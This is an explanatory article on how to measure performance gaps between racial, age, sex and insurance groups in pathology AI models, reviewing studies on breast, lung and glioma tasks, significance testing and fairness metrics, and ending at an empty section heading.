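# Performance gaps between patient groups in pathology AI: how to measure them, and whether foundation models narrow them

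## How pathology models read slides, and what a performance gap is

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at a thin, stained slice of the tumour under a microscope. Computational pathology uses software to analyse scans of these slices. From a scan, a pathology model can return a diagnosis, a grade, or an estimate of whether the tumour carries a particular gene mutation. A model can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes for one group of patients than for another. This difference is called a performance gap, and several studies have reported such gaps between racial, age, sex and insurance groups. To judge a gap, readers need to know something about how the model produces its output, what doctors do with that output, and which patients are included in each percentage.

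### From tissue to label

Laboratory staff fix the tissue in a preservative, embed it, cut a thin section and stain it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that colour cell nuclei blue and most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the section in thousands of small fields at 20× or 40× magnification, and software stitches these into one whole-slide image. A slide scanned at 20× is 1 to 2 gigabytes (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*), and one scanned at 40× often exceeds 10 billion pixels (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*). Lin, Liu and colleagues also show that hospitals leave recognisable traces in these images.

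An ordinary neural network can't process 10 billion pixels at once, so software cuts the slide into tiles. Campanella, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure in *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models*. They extract tiles at 20× magnification, where each pixel is half a micrometre wide. A tile of 256 by 256 pixels is therefore about an eighth of a millimetre wide, enough for a few dozen cells, and one slide can yield tens of thousands of tiles. An encoder turns each tile into a list of numbers, called its features. The slide is now a table with one row per tile and one column per feature, several orders of magnitude smaller than the original image.

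A second, much smaller network, the aggregator, combines the rows into a single description of the slide. In this set-up the encoder stays frozen, and only the aggregator and the final scoring layer learn the task. They learn from one label per slide, such as "squamous", because nobody has marked which tiles contain the evidence. This is called multiple instance learning, where each slide is treated as a bag of unlabelled tiles with one label for the whole bag.

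The commonest aggregator is attention pooling, which Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced. It is a weighted average in which the network learns the weights:

z = Σₖ aₖ hₖ

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)

Here hₖ is the feature list of tile k, aₖ is the tile's weight, sₖ is its relevance score, and z is the feature list for the whole slide. To compute sₖ, the network multiplies the tile's features by a matrix V, applies the tanh function to squeeze each result into the range from −1 to 1, multiplies each of these by a coefficient from a list w, and adds the products. Training sets both V and w. The first expression on the second line is a softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights of a slide sum to 1, so that a large specimen with 20,000 tiles and a small biopsy with 500 end up on the same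 scale. If a slide has only three tiles, with relevance scores of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first tile supplies about four fifths of the slide's description.

Ilse and colleagues also proposed a gated version, which Campanella and colleagues use. Tanh is nearly linear for inputs near zero, which limits the relations the network can express, so the gated version multiplies the tanh output by a second learned term between 0 and 1. Neither version uses a tile's position on the slide. Many papers display the weights as a heat map to show which tissue contributed to a result, but a high weight does not establish that the tile contains tumour.

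A final layer converts z into a score for each class. In a two-class task, the score for one class usually runs from 0 to 1, and a threshold turns it into a label. For example, the software might report adenocarcinoma if the score is above 0.5 and squamous cell carcinoma otherwise. A performance gap can arise at any of these stages. The features may describe some patients' tissue poorly, the aggregator may give too much weight to the wrong tiles, or the threshold may be poorly suited to one group even though the scores rank patients well.

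### Where the encoder comes from

For years, most groups used an encoder from general computer vision, usually ResNet-50. This network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million everyday photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. Some of the features it learns, such as edges and textures, are useful for analyzing tissue, but the rest help it distinguish everyday objects.

A pathology foundation model learns from unlabelled tissue images instead. Labelling hundreds of thousands of slides would take pathologists too long, so the training method creates tasks from the images themselves. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, trained their encoder, UNI, with DINOv2, which uses two such tasks. In self-distillation, two copies of the network receive different crops of the same tile. Training adjusts one copy,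 the student, until its output matches that of the other, the teacher, whose settings are a slow running average of the student's. In masked image modelling, the software blanks out parts of the student's input, and the student has to predict the features that the teacher computes for the missing parts. To do both tasks well, the network has to learn regularities in tissue, such as how nuclei look and how glands sit in their surroundings.

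Six encoders appear repeatedly in the research on performance gaps. The sizes come from Campanella and colleagues, except for CONCH's, which comes from *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023).

- ResNet-50: trained with labels on ImageNet photographs; the older baseline.
- CTransPath: 28 million parameters, trained without labels on 32,000 slides, mostly from public research collections.
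- UNI: 303 million parameters, trained on 100 million tiles from 100,000 slides, chiefly from two Boston hospitals.
- CONCH: trained on 1.17 million pairs of pathology images and captions, which ties image features to text.
- Virchow: 631 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tiles from about 1.5 million slides at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York.
- Prov-GigaPath: 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 171,000 slides from the US health system Providence, with a second training stage that relates the tiles of a slide to one another.

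Later models were trained on larger collections, including 3.1 million slides for Virchow's successor, according to the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025). The review also reports that a newer encoder, Atlas, beat that model by 1.1 percentage points, and cites this as tentative evidence that varied data may matter more than volume. UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath each got most or all of their slides from a single hospital system. Campanella and colleagues' comparison lists tiles, slides and organs for every encoder, but not the patients' race, age or sex.

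*Computational Pathology at Health System Scale* (2023), which compared training methods on 3 billion tiles, found that pretraining on pathology images gave better results than pretraining on natural images. Across 15 slide-level tasks, Chen and colleagues measured an average score of 77.4% for UNI and 51.0% for ResNet-50. UNI's advantage varied widely by task. It was 23 points for detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes and under 4 points for lung subtyping. These results are averages over all test patients, and an average can rise while the gap between two patient groups stays the same.

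### Three tasks, and what depends on them

**Breast subtyping** separates ductal from lobular carcinoma, the two most common forms of invasive breast cancer. Pathologists now call the ductal form "carcinoma of no special type" (*The Rationale for Postoperative MRI Surveillance in Lobular Breast Cancer*), but "ductal" persists in research datasets. Lobular tumours lack functional E-cadherin, a protein that holds cells together, so their cells invade the surrounding tissue in single file (*Oncological Outcomes of Breast-Conserving Surgery Versus Mastectomy in Invasive Lobular Breast Cancer*).

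Lobular and ductal cancers are treated in broadly the same way, but they differ in imaging, surgery and treatment before surgery. The review *Unique Molecular Alteration of Lobular Breast Cancer* puts the sensitivity of standard mammography for lobular tumours at roughly 34 to 83% in non-dense breasts and around 10% in dense ones. *Locoregional Considerations for Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* reports that surgeons more often find lobular tumour at the edge of the tissue they remove, and that more patients go on to a full mastectomy. A lobular result is therefore a reason to consider an MRI scan before the operation, which *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025* lists among the important considerations for this cancer. A patient whose lobular tumour is labelled "ductal" may go into surgery with the extent of the disease underestimated. Lobular cancers make up only 10 to 15% of new cases,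 so a model that labelled every slide ductal would be right most of the time but would miss every lobular case.

**Lung subtyping** separates adenocarcinoma (40% of lung cancers) from squamous cell carcinoma (25%), in the figures of NCI's *Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)*, a summary for doctors from the US National Cancer Institute. More hangs on the answer here:

- The chemotherapy drug pemetrexed has US approval in this disease only for non-squamous tumours, as the label in FDA's *Pemetrexed for Injection* states.
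- Bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of blood vessels, is off limits in squamous disease because these tumours tend to lie centrally and bleed easily, according to *Differences between lung adenocarcinoma and lung squamous cell carcinoma*.
- Doctors regard genetic testing as mandatory in adenocarcinoma, where it often turns up a mutation that a targeted drug can act on, as the review *Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* explains.

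The two errors therefore do different harm. If the error isn't corrected, a patient wrongly labeled "squamous" can miss the genetic test and any targeted drug it would have led to, while a patient wrongly labeled "adenocarcinoma" can receive a drug that can cause bleeding in the lung.

**IDH1 mutation prediction** concerns glioma, a family of brain tumours. IDH1 and its relative IDH2 are proteins that help cells make energy, and mutated forms can help a tumour grow. About 80% of grade 2 gliomas carry an IDH1 mutation and about 4% an IDH2 mutation, according to MDedge's *FDA Approves First Targeted Therapy for Gliomas With IDH Mutations*. Mutation status has decided who can receive the drug vorasidenib since August 2024, when the FDA (2024) approved it for patients aged 12 and over with grade 2 astrocytoma or oligodendroglioma after surgery. Vorasidenib inhibits both mutated proteins. In the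 331-patient trial behind the approval, patients on vorasidenib progressed or died at about 39% of the rate of those on placebo (hazard ratio 0.39).

That trial identified the mutation with a laboratory gene test, which a prediction from an H&E slide does not replace. Polit, Bahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, see such predictions as triage, a way to choose cases for confirmatory testing. In triage, a missed mutation is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to a gene test that comes back negative, whereas a patient the model misses may never have the test.

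### Counting the errors

In this invented example, a lung model has labelled 260 patients from two groups, using the same threshold for everyone. Adenocarcinoma is the class of interest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma, labelled adenocarcinoma | 108 | 32 |
| Adenocarcinoma, labelled squamous | 12 | 8 |
| Squamous, labelled adenocarcinoma | 8 | 2 |
| Squamous, labelled squamous | 72 | 18 |
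| **Sensitivity** | 108 / 120 = 90% | 32 / 40 = 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 8 / 80 = 10% | 2 / 20 = 10% |

Sensitivity for a class is the share of its true cases that the model labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of cases outside the class that the model assigns to it. In a two-class task such as this one, the false positive rate for adenocarcinoma is the share of squamous tumours that the model misses, so a paper that reports sensitivity for both classes covers both kinds of error.

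A performance gap is the difference in a stated measure between two groups, or between the best and worst groups when there are more than two. Here the gap is 10 percentage points in sensitivity and zero in false positive rate, so saying "the model has a gap" means little without naming the measure. The gap isn't visible in the overall accuracy of 88%. Four more correct labels among the 40 adenocarcinoma patients in group B would close the sensitivity gap.

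Calculating AUROC, the third common measure, requires the scores themselves, not just the table. Pairing each adenocarcinoma patient with each squamous patient in group A gives 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the adenocarcinoma patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a group, two groups can have the same AUROC but different sensitivities at a shared threshold.

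A gap in this sense only describes a difference in performance between patient groups. Some researchers call such a gap a bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, for example, defines biases as differences in performance for or against a subpopulation. The word "bias" suggests a fault in the model, but the gap alone does not show whether the model, the mix of diagnoses, the hospitals or chance produced it.

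### TCGA, race and ancestry

Much of this research uses one public source, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). Two US government institutes began TCGA in 2006, and it characterised over 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples from 33 cancer types, according to NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*. The samples came from about 11,000 patients, according to the public data registry of AWS, Amazon's cloud service. TCGA also holds around 30,000 slide images. It suits audits because it links slides to gene sequencing and patient records, so auditors can get the image, the true IDH1 status and the recorded race from one download.

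TCGA has two drawbacks. The first is that some encoders were trained on its slides. CTransPath was trained on nearly all of them, and Chen and colleagues show how this can distort a test result. On IDH1 prediction, with aggregators trained on TCGA, CTransPath reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the sensitivities for the two classes) of 89.1% on held-out TCGA slides but 83.6% on slides from a separate European brain tumour collection. UNI, which was not trained on TCGA, rose from 80.8% to 85.6%. A comparison on TCGA alone would therefore have favoured CTransPath, even though UNI did better on the European slides.

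The other drawback is that most of the patients have European ancestry. *Ancestry-specific predisposing germline variants in cancer* analysed 9,899 TCGA cases, of which about 83% had European genetic ancestry, 10% African and 7% East Asian. That is fewer than 1,000 patients of African ancestry, or about 29 per cancer type if they were spread evenly.

Genetic ancestry is estimated from DNA, while self-reported race is the category recorded for the patient at enrolment. For TCGA, researchers estimated ancestry by applying five methods to each patient's genetic data and taking the majority result. Self-reported race is missing for some TCGA patients. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) describes self-reported race as an imperfect proxy for ancestry that also reflects social, environmental and healthcare-related factors.

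*Race-associated Molecular Changes in Gynecologic Malignancies* reports that race and ancestry agree in 95.6% of the TCGA cases that have both. Even when they agree, ancestry can vary a good deal within a category. *Chromatin Accessibility Landscape of Human Triple-negative Breast Cancer Cell Lines Reveals Variation* reports that, in a subset of 112 TCGA samples, patients who identified as Black had 83.2% African ancestry on average, and those who identified as White had 96.7% European ancestry. Agreement can also be much lower for people who fit none of the main categories. In the data behind the skin cancer risk model in *A highly accurate risk factor-based XGBoost multiethnic model for identifying patients*, race and ancestry matched for more than 85% of people in each of the main ancestry groups, but for only 12.5% of those in the group "other".

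So a performance gap between Black and White patients in TCGA is, to a close approximation, also a gap between patients of mainly African and mainly European ancestry, and it is hard to separate the two with these data. The gap could come from inherited differences in tumour biology, later diagnosis, or treatment at different hospitals.

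## Gaps found in subtyping and mutation prediction

Two studies provide the main measurements of performance gaps in pathology AI. *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, published in April 2024 by Anurag Vaidya, Faisal Mahmood and colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, measured gaps in three tasks. The differences between race groups ranged from about 4 to 30%, depending on the task and the measure. In December 2025, Shih-Yen Lin, Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues at Harvard Medical School published an audit of four models across 20 cancer types, which gives an idea of how often gaps occur. Going by these two studies, an auditor should expect a significant gap in perhaps three tasks out of ten.

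### Race gaps in breast, lung and brain tumours

Vaidya's team trained models for breast subtyping, lung subtyping and IDH1 mutation prediction on slides from TCGA and from EBRAINS, a brain tumour atlas. Most patients in both collections are white. The team tested the models on more than 4,300 cancer patients from Mass General Brigham and TCGA, according to the hospital group's announcement of the study, *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*. Mahmood said this was the first comprehensive analysis of its kind on independent test data.

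The models were right more often for white patients than for Black patients. The difference was 3.7% in breast subtyping, 10.9% in lung subtyping and 16% in IDH1 prediction. HealthITAnalytics' *Self-supervised foundation models mitigate bias in histopathology AI*, a trade-press report on the same study, puts the breast gap at 3%.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. Mass General Brigham describes them as disparities "in producing correct classifications", which could mean overall accuracy, an average of the class sensitivities or something else. They could also be percentage points or relative differences. The figures rank the three tasks by the size of the gap, but another auditor can't use them as a benchmark for a gap in sensitivity or AUROC.

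In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) mainly studied chest X-rays, but they also checked whether the gaps reported in nine published studies were larger than chance would produce. Vaidya's was the only pathology study among the nine. For each tumour class in it, they used a clearer measure of the gap, the highest sensitivity among three race groups minus the lowest.

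A gap of this kind can't be negative. Even if a model is equally good for all three groups, luck will put one of them on top and another at the bottom, and in small groups they will land further apart. To find out how far, Lotfinia and colleagues assigned all three groups the same sensitivity, drew 2,000 random sets of results for groups of the actual sizes, and recorded the gap in each set. The p-value is then:

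p = (1 + number of draws with a gap at least as large as the reported one) / (1 + 2,000)

A small p-value means that a gap as large as the reported one would rarely arise by chance if the model performed equally well for both groups. They ran dozens of comparisons, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms among the significant results. They called a gap significant if its corrected p-value was below 0.05.

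| Class | Test patients from | Cases in smallest race group | Gap in sensitivity (points) | Average gap by chance (points) | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal breast cancer | Mass General Brigham | 69 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.447 |
| Lobular breast cancer | Mass General Brigham | 55 | 17.5 | 5.8 | 0.004 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | Mass General Brigham | 100 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 0.006 |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma | Mass General Brigham | 26 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 0.602 |
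| Glioma, IDH1-mutant | TCGA | 15 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 0.036 |
| Glioma, no IDH1 mutation | TCGA | 9 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 0.524 |

Three of the six gaps are significant, and all three are in classes where a missed case could harm the patient. Out of every 100 patients with lobular cancer, the model mislabelled 17 or 18 more as ductal in the worst group than in the best. Surgeons might have wanted an MRI scan of these patients before operating. For adenocarcinoma, the difference is about 8 in 100, and each of those patients could miss a genetic test. For IDH1-mutant glioma, it is about 30 in 100, which would be a serious failing in a triage tool.

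The IDH1 figure is also based on the fewest patients. The smallest group had 15 mutant cases, so each case changes that group's sensitivity by 6.7 points. If that group had the lowest sensitivity, four or five patients account for the whole gap. For gliomas without the mutation, the smallest group had nine cases, so a single case accounts for 11 points, as much as the entire gap reported for these tumors. Mass General Brigham names the small number of patients in some groups as a limitation of the study.

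The IDH1 result also needs caution because the test treats every case as independent, which is wrong if some patients contributed several slides. In their own chest X-ray data, where many patients had several images, Lotfinia and colleagues found that the sensitivity gap expected by chance was typically 1.44 times as large when they resampled whole patients instead of counting images. They adjusted the published X-ray studies for this but not the pathology study. If the chance gaps in the pathology study were scaled up by the same factor, the lobular and adenocarcinoma gaps would still be a little over twice the chance level, but the IDH1 gap would fall to 1.6 times the chance level and would probably no longer be significant. This calculation is rough because the factor comes from X-rays, and the right factor for slides may well be smaller.

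The lung figures don't quite agree either. The announced gap between white and Black patients is 10.9%, while the sensitivity gaps between the best and worst of three groups are 7.9 and 7.3 points for the two classes. If the three groups include white and Black patients, the gap between those two can't be larger than the gap between best and worst on the same measure and model. So if the model was the same, the 10.9% can't be a gap in the sensitivity of either class, or in balanced accuracy, where the gap could be at most 7.6 points, the average of the two. The announcement and the retest must therefore have used different measures or different models. A different encoder could explain the discrepancy, since Vaidya's team found smaller gaps with foundation models, and Lotfinia and colleagues list the gaps by class without naming an encoder. The sensitivity figures are safer for an auditor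 to quote, because at least the measure, the group sizes and the test are known.

EGFR mutation prediction also shows a gap between patient groups, though the group at a disadvantage is not the same as in the IDH1 result. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* covers 2,098 patients from the US and Europe with lung adenocarcinoma, a cancer in which roughly 15 to 25% of tumours carry a mutation in the EGFR gene. The openly available models achieved high accuracy overall but did worse in Asian patients and on samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs. If Asian patients supplied more of the pleural samples, specimen type could explain part of the gap between patient groups.

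### Gaps by age and insurance

Vaidya's team also found what Mass General Brigham calls "substantial variability" by age group and insurance type. The announcement gives no figures for either, so these gaps can't be compared with the ones for race.

The effects of age and insurance are also hard to separate. In the US, Medicare is public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, while Medicaid covers people on low incomes. In the chest X-ray data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, comparing insurance groups largely meant comparing older people with younger ones. Patients aged 60 or older accounted for 81% of images from Medicare patients, 28% from Medicaid patients and 32% from privately insured patients.

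Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 of 117 X-ray models. When the researchers compared patients in the same age band, none of the models had a significant difference. The number of models with a significant gap in false positive rate fell from 116 to 18. Some of that drop is probably because smaller groups make gaps harder to detect, but the typical false positive gap also shrank, from 8.9 to 6.3 points. Results may differ for tissue slides, but an insurance gap in a pathology model needs the same check before anyone treats it as separate from age.

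### An audit of 20 cancer types

Vaidya's study covers three tasks, which is too few to say how common gaps are. Yu's group ran a broader study, described by Caruso in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, the medical school's own report on the work. According to Caruso, the team tested four deep-learning models on a large repository of slides from several institutions, covering 20 cancer types. The models had to detect cancer and tell one type from another, and the team compared results by self-reported race, gender and age.

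All four models did worse for some groups. Caruso puts the share of affected tasks at around 29%, and *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* gives it as 29.3%, counting significant disparities by race, gender or age. The affected tasks included:

- lung subtyping, where the models struggled with African American patients and with men;
- breast subtyping, where they struggled with younger patients;
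- detection of breast, kidney, thyroid and stomach cancer, where they had trouble in certain groups that Caruso does not identify.

The lung result agrees with Vaidya's, which makes lung subtyping in Black patients the best-supported gap in this field. The evidence would be stronger if we knew the two studies used different patients, but Caruso does not name the repository. An auditor who looked only for gaps affecting minorities would have missed the result for men.

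Detection errors are more serious than subtyping errors. A patient whose lung cancer is assigned the wrong subtype still has a cancer diagnosis, and a later test may correct the subtype. If a model misses a stomach cancer and nobody catches the mistake, the patient goes undiagnosed.

An auditor would want to know which encoders the four models used and how the team decided that a gap was significant, but neither is established. Caruso describes the models only as "standard," which makes the 29% hard to apply. If the encoders were older ones such as ResNet-50, the figure may overstate the problem in current models. If they were foundation models, it describes gaps that remain after switching to them.

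The significance rule could matter even more. Suppose there were no real gaps and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, with no correction for the number of tests. With one test per task, about 5% of tasks would show a "significant" gap by chance. If the team tested race, gender and age separately and counted a task as affected when any of the three was significant, the figure would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If a gap in any one of the four models were also enough, each task would have 12 tests and the figure would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. These calculations assume the tests are independent. The last figure would be lower in practice, because four models applied to the same slides will tend to make the same mistakes. With a correction like the one Lotfinia and colleagues used, only about one in 20 of the flagged gaps should be a false alarm, and nearly all of the 29% would be real.

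Readers can't tell whether the headline figure describes a widespread problem or a modest one without knowing which rule Yu's group used. There is no sign that the rule was loose.

Caruso also reports Yu's view that the gaps arise because the models pick up demographic information from the slides and rely on it. The audit figures alone don't establish this because, as *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* points out, a model can perform unequally across patient groups without using such information.

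### The two studies side by side

| | Vaidya, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) | Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Breast subtyping, lung subtyping, IDH1 prediction | Cancer detection and subtyping in 20 cancer types |
| Patients | More than 4,300, from Mass General Brigham and TCGA | A large repository from several institutions; number not established |
| Groups compared | Race, age, insurance | Self-reported race, gender, age |
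| Measure | "Correct classifications" in the announcement; sensitivity by class in the later retest | Accuracy of diagnosis, with no exact measure established |
| Size of gap | White–Black: 3.7%, 10.9% and 16%. Best–worst of three race groups: 5.7 to 29.5 points | Not established |
| How often | 3 of 6 race gaps in sensitivity significant | About 29% of tasks |

In the last row, half of the gaps were significant in one study and under a third in the other, but this is only weak evidence that the studies disagree. The first study made only six comparisons, and if the true rate were 29%, three or more of the six would be significant about a quarter of the time. The researchers also picked its tasks for a study of bias, whereas the Harvard audit covered many cancers.

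Neither study provides the information missing from the other. A gap of 3 points and a gap of 30 points count equally toward the 29%, as long as both are significant. The 29% is also a share of tasks, not of patients, so one affected task in a common cancer such as breast cancer could involve more people than several in rare cancers.

### The tasks with no significant gap

Yu's group found no significant gap in about 71% of the tasks. This suggests that these models do not always produce large gaps, and that a particular model may well pass an audit on a particular task. It also means that a bad result in lung subtyping is weak evidence of how the same model would do in, say, kidney cancer, so each task needs to be checked separately.

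The 71% does not mean that the models worked equally well for everyone in those tasks. Lotfinia and colleagues make this point about their own results, and the lung figures in Vaidya's study illustrate it. The gap was 7.9 points for adenocarcinoma and 7.3 points for squamous cell carcinoma, but only the first was significant, largely because the smallest group had 100 cases of adenocarcinoma and only 26 of squamous cell carcinoma. A tally like the Harvard one would count the squamous result as "no significant gap".

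Lotfinia and colleagues used chest X-rays to measure how often a test misses a real gap. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was due to chance, and then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group to make the model perform worse on it. With moderate noise, which typically left an AUROC gap of about 4 points, their test detected the gap only 25% of the time. With twice as much noise and a typical gap of about 8 points, it detected the gap 64% of the time. Those test sets had thousands of patients. Pathology test sets are often much smaller, so an even larger gap could go undetected in a cancer type with a few dozen patients in its smallest group.

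Lotfinia and colleagues therefore publish a critical value next to each result, which is roughly the smallest gap that would have been significant in their test before correction for multiple testing. In one of their two hospitals with recorded race, the typical critical value for AUROC was 8.2 points and the typical observed gap was 6.0. None of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC there, but a true gap of several points could have gone undetected. The Harvard audit has no established critical values, so we can't tell how many of the 71% are tasks with small gaps and how many had too few patients to show whether there was a gap.

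## Choosing the patient groups, the measure and the number of patients

Before running the model, an auditor should decide, and write down, which patients to compare, which errors to count and how many patients each comparison needs. With several attributes, several ways of grouping patients and three or four measures, there are dozens of possible gaps. Someone who chooses among them afterwards can usually find a large or small gap to suit their preference.

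### Which patients to compare

Studies usually group patients by race, sex and age, and by insurance where hospitals record it. Each attribute needs its own comparison. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a small invented example in which a model satisfies a fairness criterion for men and women but fails it for White and Black patients. Earlier findings are a good guide to which comparisons should come first. For lung subtyping, the first comparisons should be between Black and White patients and between men and women, since the Harvard audit found both gaps. For breast subtyping, the first should be between younger and older patients.

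Grouping patients by two attributes at once can reveal a gap that neither attribute shows alone, but the groups quickly become small. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) used a census dataset of almost 49,000 people. Dividing them into five race categories and eight ten-year age bands gave 40 combinations, many of which contained only one person.

Grouping patients by the recorded attributes may also miss those for whom the model works worst. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of a chest X-ray model in which software searched the data for groups in which the model performed unusually. The model's sensitivity for an enlarged heart ranged from 10% to 98% across the groups the software found, a wider range than across the standard recorded groups. But a search for bad results will turn some up by chance,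 so a group found this way needs checking in new patients.

### Patients with no recorded race

Race is often missing from patient data. *Analysis of Racial/Ethnic Representation in Select Basic and Applied Cancer Research Studies* found no recorded race or ethnicity for 11.6% of almost 13,000 people in TCGA and TARGET, another US cancer genomics project. The counts in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* give a share of 19% for the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York.

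*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests conformal prediction, a method that lets a model abstain when it is unsure, and also compares patient groups. Its two lung cancer cohorts, from the US tumour collections TCGA and CPTAC, show how much depends on how patients are grouped.

| Race group as published | TCGA patients | CPTAC patients |
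|---|---|---|
| White | 678 | 244 |
| Asian | no separate group | 123 |
| Others | 98 | 49 |
| Not reported | 165 | no separate group |
| **Total** | **941** | **416** |

In the TCGA cohort, "Not reported" counts as a racial group, so the gap between the best and worst groups could be between White patients and patients whose race wasn't recorded. Such a result would be hard to interpret, because patients with missing race are a mixture of all the other groups and may come mostly from hospitals that don't collect the information.

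Lotfinia and colleagues excluded patients with no recorded race from the race comparison, which is the better default. Exclusion can still distort the gap if the model does unusually well or badly on those patients. Suppose the model recognises 32 of 40 adenocarcinomas in group B, a sensitivity of 80%, and another 10 group B patients with adenocarcinoma have no recorded race. The true sensitivity would be 84% (42 of 50) if the model got all 10 right and 64% (32 of 50) if it got all 10 wrong. An auditor won't know how many of the missing patients belong to group B, but can repeat the calculation with several plausible numbers. If the conclusion changes within that range, the missing data are too important to ignore.

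A third option is to estimate race. US researchers often use BISG, which combines surname and address to give each person a probability of belonging to each of six racial or ethnic groups. Audits that weight people by these probabilities can get the gap wrong if outcomes still differ by actual group among people with the same probabilities. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives a limit on the size of this error. However, tissue archives rarely include the names and addresses that BISG needs. TCGA does have genetic ancestry, but using it to fill in missing race mixes two definitions within one group, so a separate comparison by ancestry is cleaner.

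### When to merge small groups

Zhang and colleagues merged race categories with fewer than 20 patients into "Others", but this rule doesn't seem to explain the 98 patients in that group in the TCGA cohort. *Impact of HFE variants and sex in lung cancer* lists 80 TCGA lung tumour samples from Black patients, 17 from Asian patients and 1 from an American Indian patient, which also add up to 98. The two studies' overall totals differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that about four fifths of "Others" are Black patients, enough for a group of their own. If so, the cohort could have supported a rough comparison of White and Black patients, the comparison with the most evidence of a gap in lung subtyping.

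"Other" also means different things in different studies. At Mount Sinai, it covers Pacific Islander and American Indian patients and those recorded as "Other Race", while Hispanic patients have their own category. *Genomic landscape of lung adenocarcinomas in different races* puts Hispanic and multiracial patients in "Other". A gap for "Other" patients in one audit therefore can't confirm or contradict one in another.

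Merging groups can also hide a gap. Suppose a model recognises 90% of adenocarcinomas in White patients, 16 of 20 in Black patients and 20 of 20 in Asian patients. Merging the Black and Asian patients gives a sensitivity of 36 out of 40, also 90%, so an auditor would find no gap even though the model missed a fifth of the cancers in Black patients.

Merging patient groups is defensible when the alternative is to leave patients out. The auditor should then set the merging rule before seeing any results and publish the raw count for every original category, even if it is only "6 of 9". Nine patients are too few for a statistical test, but other researchers can combine them with their own.

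The best level of detail for patient groups may differ between training and evaluation. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), a study outside medicine, trained models with Asian and Pacific Islander people labelled as one group, a few groups or many, but always measured the gap between the most detailed groups. Training with the most detailed labels did not always give the smallest gap, possibly because models overfit to small groups. The study also required at least 300 people in each detailed group, with 30 positive and 30 negative cases, which is far stricter than a minimum of 20 patients.

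Borrowing data from other patients is another alternative to merging groups. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) evaluates a COVID-19 risk model separately in five racial and ethnic groups, one of them very small, by adding information from 8,449 other patients in the same health system. This can make an estimate more precise if the borrowed patients resemble the audited ones. For pathology, their slides would probably need to come from the same laboratory and scanner.

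### Which errors to count

Researchers have given names to the most common standards of equal performance. Write Y for the true class (1 for the class of interest, 0 otherwise), Ŷ for the label the model assigns, and A for the patient's group. Xu and colleagues list these two among the most widely used:

- **Equal opportunity**: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a. In words, sensitivity is equal.
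- **Equalised odds**: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) is the same for every group as well. Sensitivity and false positive rate are both equal.

The choice of measure depends on which errors do harm. In triage for IDH1 mutations, a missed mutation is much worse than an unnecessary gene test, so equal opportunity for the mutant class is the natural standard. In lung subtyping, both errors can lead to the wrong drug, so equalised odds is the appropriate standard.

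Sensitivity alone can mislead, though. In the chest X-ray audit that searched for hidden groups, the group with 98% sensitivity also had a 98% false positive rate, because the model called nearly everyone in it positive. An auditor should therefore report both rates, even when only one decides whether the model passes.

Two other standards are less suitable for pathology. Demographic parity requires the model to assign a label equally often in every group. But *Race-Associated EGFR and KRAS Mutation Profiles in Lung Adenocarcinoma* reports that EGFR mutations are more common in tumours from Asian patients, so an accurate model has to predict them more often in those patients. Accuracy parity requires equal overall accuracy, which depends on each group's mix of cases. For example, a breast model that is right for 95% of ductal and 75% of lobular cancers in every group would still have an accuracy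 of 93% in a group where 10% of cancers are lobular and 91% in a group where 20% are.

### Ranking gaps and threshold gaps

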